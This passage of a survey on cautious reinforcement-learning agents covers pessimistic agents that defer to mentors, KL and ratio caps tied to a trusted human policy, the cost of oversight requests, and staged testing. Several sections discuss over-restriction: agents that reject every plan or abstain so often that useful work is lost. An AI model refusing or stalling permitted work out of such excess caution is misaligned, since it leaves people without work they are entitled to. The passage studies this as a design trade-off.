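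Caution did not cause the loss of breadth in these studies. Chen and colleagues used no KL penalty, and neither did Yue and colleagues in their main comparison of algorithms. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This was one test with one weight, but it is a reason to doubt that a weak penalty preserves the base model's variety. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about those systems' limits.

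### When no plan is acceptable

An agent that always prepares for the worst may reject every available action. In 1994, Heger proposed a learning rule that chooses the action with the best worst-case return. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments. One reason is that the rule ignores how likely the worst case is. If every route a delivery robot could take has some chance of a fatal accident, all the routes have the same worst case, so the rule gives the robot no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-ten risk.

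Gaskett's alternative was to assume that, at each future step, the agent takes the worst action with probability p and the best one otherwise:

value of the next situation = (1 − p) · max Q + p · min Q

Suppose a cliff path earns 10 if the robot walks properly and −100 if it takes the worst possible step, while an inland path earns 8 or 0 in the same two cases. If the probability p of the worst step is 0.01, the cliff path is worth 8.9 on average and the inland path 7.9. If p is 0.05, they are worth 4.5 and 7.6, so the robot goes inland. Designers have to choose p, which sets how cautious the robot is.

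Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead defers to its mentor whenever every plan has a worst-case return of zero. This can happen for trivial reasons. For example, every action at step 1,000 causes an event that has never happened before, namely reaching step 1,000. If the agent still considers a world in which rewards stop at that step, all its plans look worthless, and without a mentor it would have no basis for choosing. After the mentor chooses, the next positive reward rules out that world-model, and the agent can carry on. Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so such blockages happen only finitely often.

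Recent measurements of over-restriction are mixed. Consensus sampling abstained in most attempts in one set of simulations, but language-model agents that could quit risky tasks lost little helpfulness, because they mostly quit tasks they would have mishandled. An agent's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work caution prevents, unless someone also checks what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead.

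### Who answers the requests

Theorems about asking for help count requests but usually treat each answer as immediate and free. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second and asks about 1% of them, or 360 an hour. If each request takes a person 30 seconds, the agent needs three people working without a break. A falling rate of requests eventually solves this for one agent in a stable setting, but it helps less when 10,000 copies of the agent all meet the same new situation on the same morning.

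Some decisions can't wait. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in three seconds, and a distracted driver may need longer than that to understand the situation. Designers need a safe default for such cases, such as braking, but braking can itself be dangerous on a motorway. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback" of their approach.

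The helper may also fail to see the danger. Cohen and Hutter make this point about systems that rely on a mentor to step in. If a disaster takes a complicated series of actions to cause, people might never stumble into it themselves, but they also might not recognise those actions when an agent is halfway through them.

Handing over the choice doesn't fully solve this problem. A doctor may be completely reliable with patients whose treatment they planned, but much less so when an agent asks for the next step in an unfamiliar combination of drugs. The trusted policy's good record comes from situations it reached by its own choices. Kosoy's theorem avoids the problem by requiring the advisor to be safe in every state, including those only the agent would have entered, which a real advisor's record can't establish. Designers can reduce the problem by also limiting the agent's earlier steps,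 or by having it ask before it begins an unfamiliar course instead of partway through.

### Old habits and new emergencies

A ratio cap also limits how quickly an agent can drop the trusted policy's bad habits. If the trusted policy follows a habit with probability m, the other actions have a total probability of 1 − m. A cap of c lets the agent raise that total to at most c(1 − m), so it has to follow the habit with probability at least

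1 − c · (1 − m)

Suppose a doctor prescribes useless antibiotics for 95% of colds. Under a cap of 2, the agent has to prescribe them for at least 90% of colds, and under a cap of 10, for at least 50%. It can stop entirely only if the cap is 20 or more. The support constraint also lets it stop entirely, and under a KL limit, stopping uses about 3 nats. In every case, the agent also needs a reward that is higher for not prescribing them. If the proxy reward measures patient satisfaction and patients like getting antibiotics, the agent may prescribe them even more often than the doctor.

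Emergencies are harder. The pilots have never shut down an engine in mid-air, but doing so may be the right response to an engine fire. They would know that, so the action is in the support of their actual policy, but it isn't in a record that contains no fires. An agent limited to actions in the record can't shut down the engine. If the agent is limited by a learned copy of the pilots' policy, whether it can do so depends on how the copy generalises. An agent that excludes any action the pilots might never take has to ask them during the fire.

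Recorded drills and simulator sessions can fill such gaps for foreseen emergencies. In unforeseen ones, the harm from inaction may be as irreversible as the harm from a mistake, and limiting the agent's actions does nothing to prevent it.

### Better results from familiar steps

One reply to these objections is that an agent can outperform people without unfamiliar actions, by combining familiar ones more reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities this way, by making the model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve until it can complete a long chain of them.

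Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training triples the chance of getting each step right, to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time.

Harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful course of action by the same arithmetic. A cap of 3 on each step permits the improvement, but a cap of 10 on the whole run limits the success rate to about one in 17,000. The improvement also uses about 8 nats of KL divergence, so an agent with a lifetime budget of 20 nats would run out during its third problem. Designers could give the agent a new budget for each problem if nothing it does in one problem carries over to the next, which is a reasonable assumption for exam questions but not for an agent that manages a company's accounts.

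Cohen and Hutter also expect their pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed, and that an agent that is 99% pessimistic could still exploit those patterns. This argument is informal, and they prove only mentor-level performance. They note that the only stronger guarantee known for such general environments, eventually matching the best possible policy, is incompatible with safe behaviour.

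Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any KL limit meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour, including their own, "could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence". If the best solution to a problem looks nothing like what people would do, their agent won't use it. They offer a way to avoid catastrophe with "decently-superhuman performance", but "no roadmap to A+ performance".

### Widening the trusted set

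The simplest way to widen the trusted policy is to include more people in it. If one doctor in 100 prescribes the new drug to everyone, a policy that picks a doctor at random for each patient prescribes it 1% of the time. That puts the drug in the policy's support, along with every doctor's mistakes.

A second way is to test new actions in stages. Doctors could try the drug on a few patients under close supervision, then on more, and add it to the trusted policy if the results are good. Conformal policy control works similarly over several rounds. Prinster and colleagues found that moderate limits can even save effort by avoiding useless trials.

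Testing in stages works for common harms but not for very rare ones. If 300 patients take a drug and none dies, doctors can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients. For a disaster that could happen only once, such as the collapse of a national power grid, no number of trials is safe. Designers should also keep measuring the total change from the original policy, not just the change at each stage.

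An agent can learn new actions from a teacher instead of from its own trials. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model guidance on a few problems slightly too hard for it. Once some of its attempts succeeded, ordinary training could take over, and pass@256 improved more consistently than without the guidance. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

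Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared supervised training on a teacher's examples with reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model and dataset. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva, the base model solved 63% of the questions. It solved 67% after supervised training, and 55% after reinforcement learning instead. A teacher's safety advantage is that people can inspect the examples before the agent learns from them. But a stronger model is a suitable teacher only if people have reason to trust it too.

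### Limits only where mistakes are permanent

Designers could also restrict the agent only where it might do permanent damage. An office agent might make 1,000 decisions a day, of which only ten, such as whether to send an email, can't be undone. It could ask about those ten and experiment freely with the rest, including how it drafts the email.

This works well where people already know which actions can't be undone, such as deleting backups or amputating a limb. An agent can't safely discover the full list by experiment, just as Kosoy's agent couldn't safely test which of two actions was a trap. People therefore have to supply the list, and the method doesn't guard against any irreversible action they leave out.

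Reversible steps can also lead to irreversible results, as when small reductions in a patient's insulin add up. Designers would have to limit the cumulative change as well, or have the agent check at each step that the trusted policy could still recover. That check requires an accurate model of the world.
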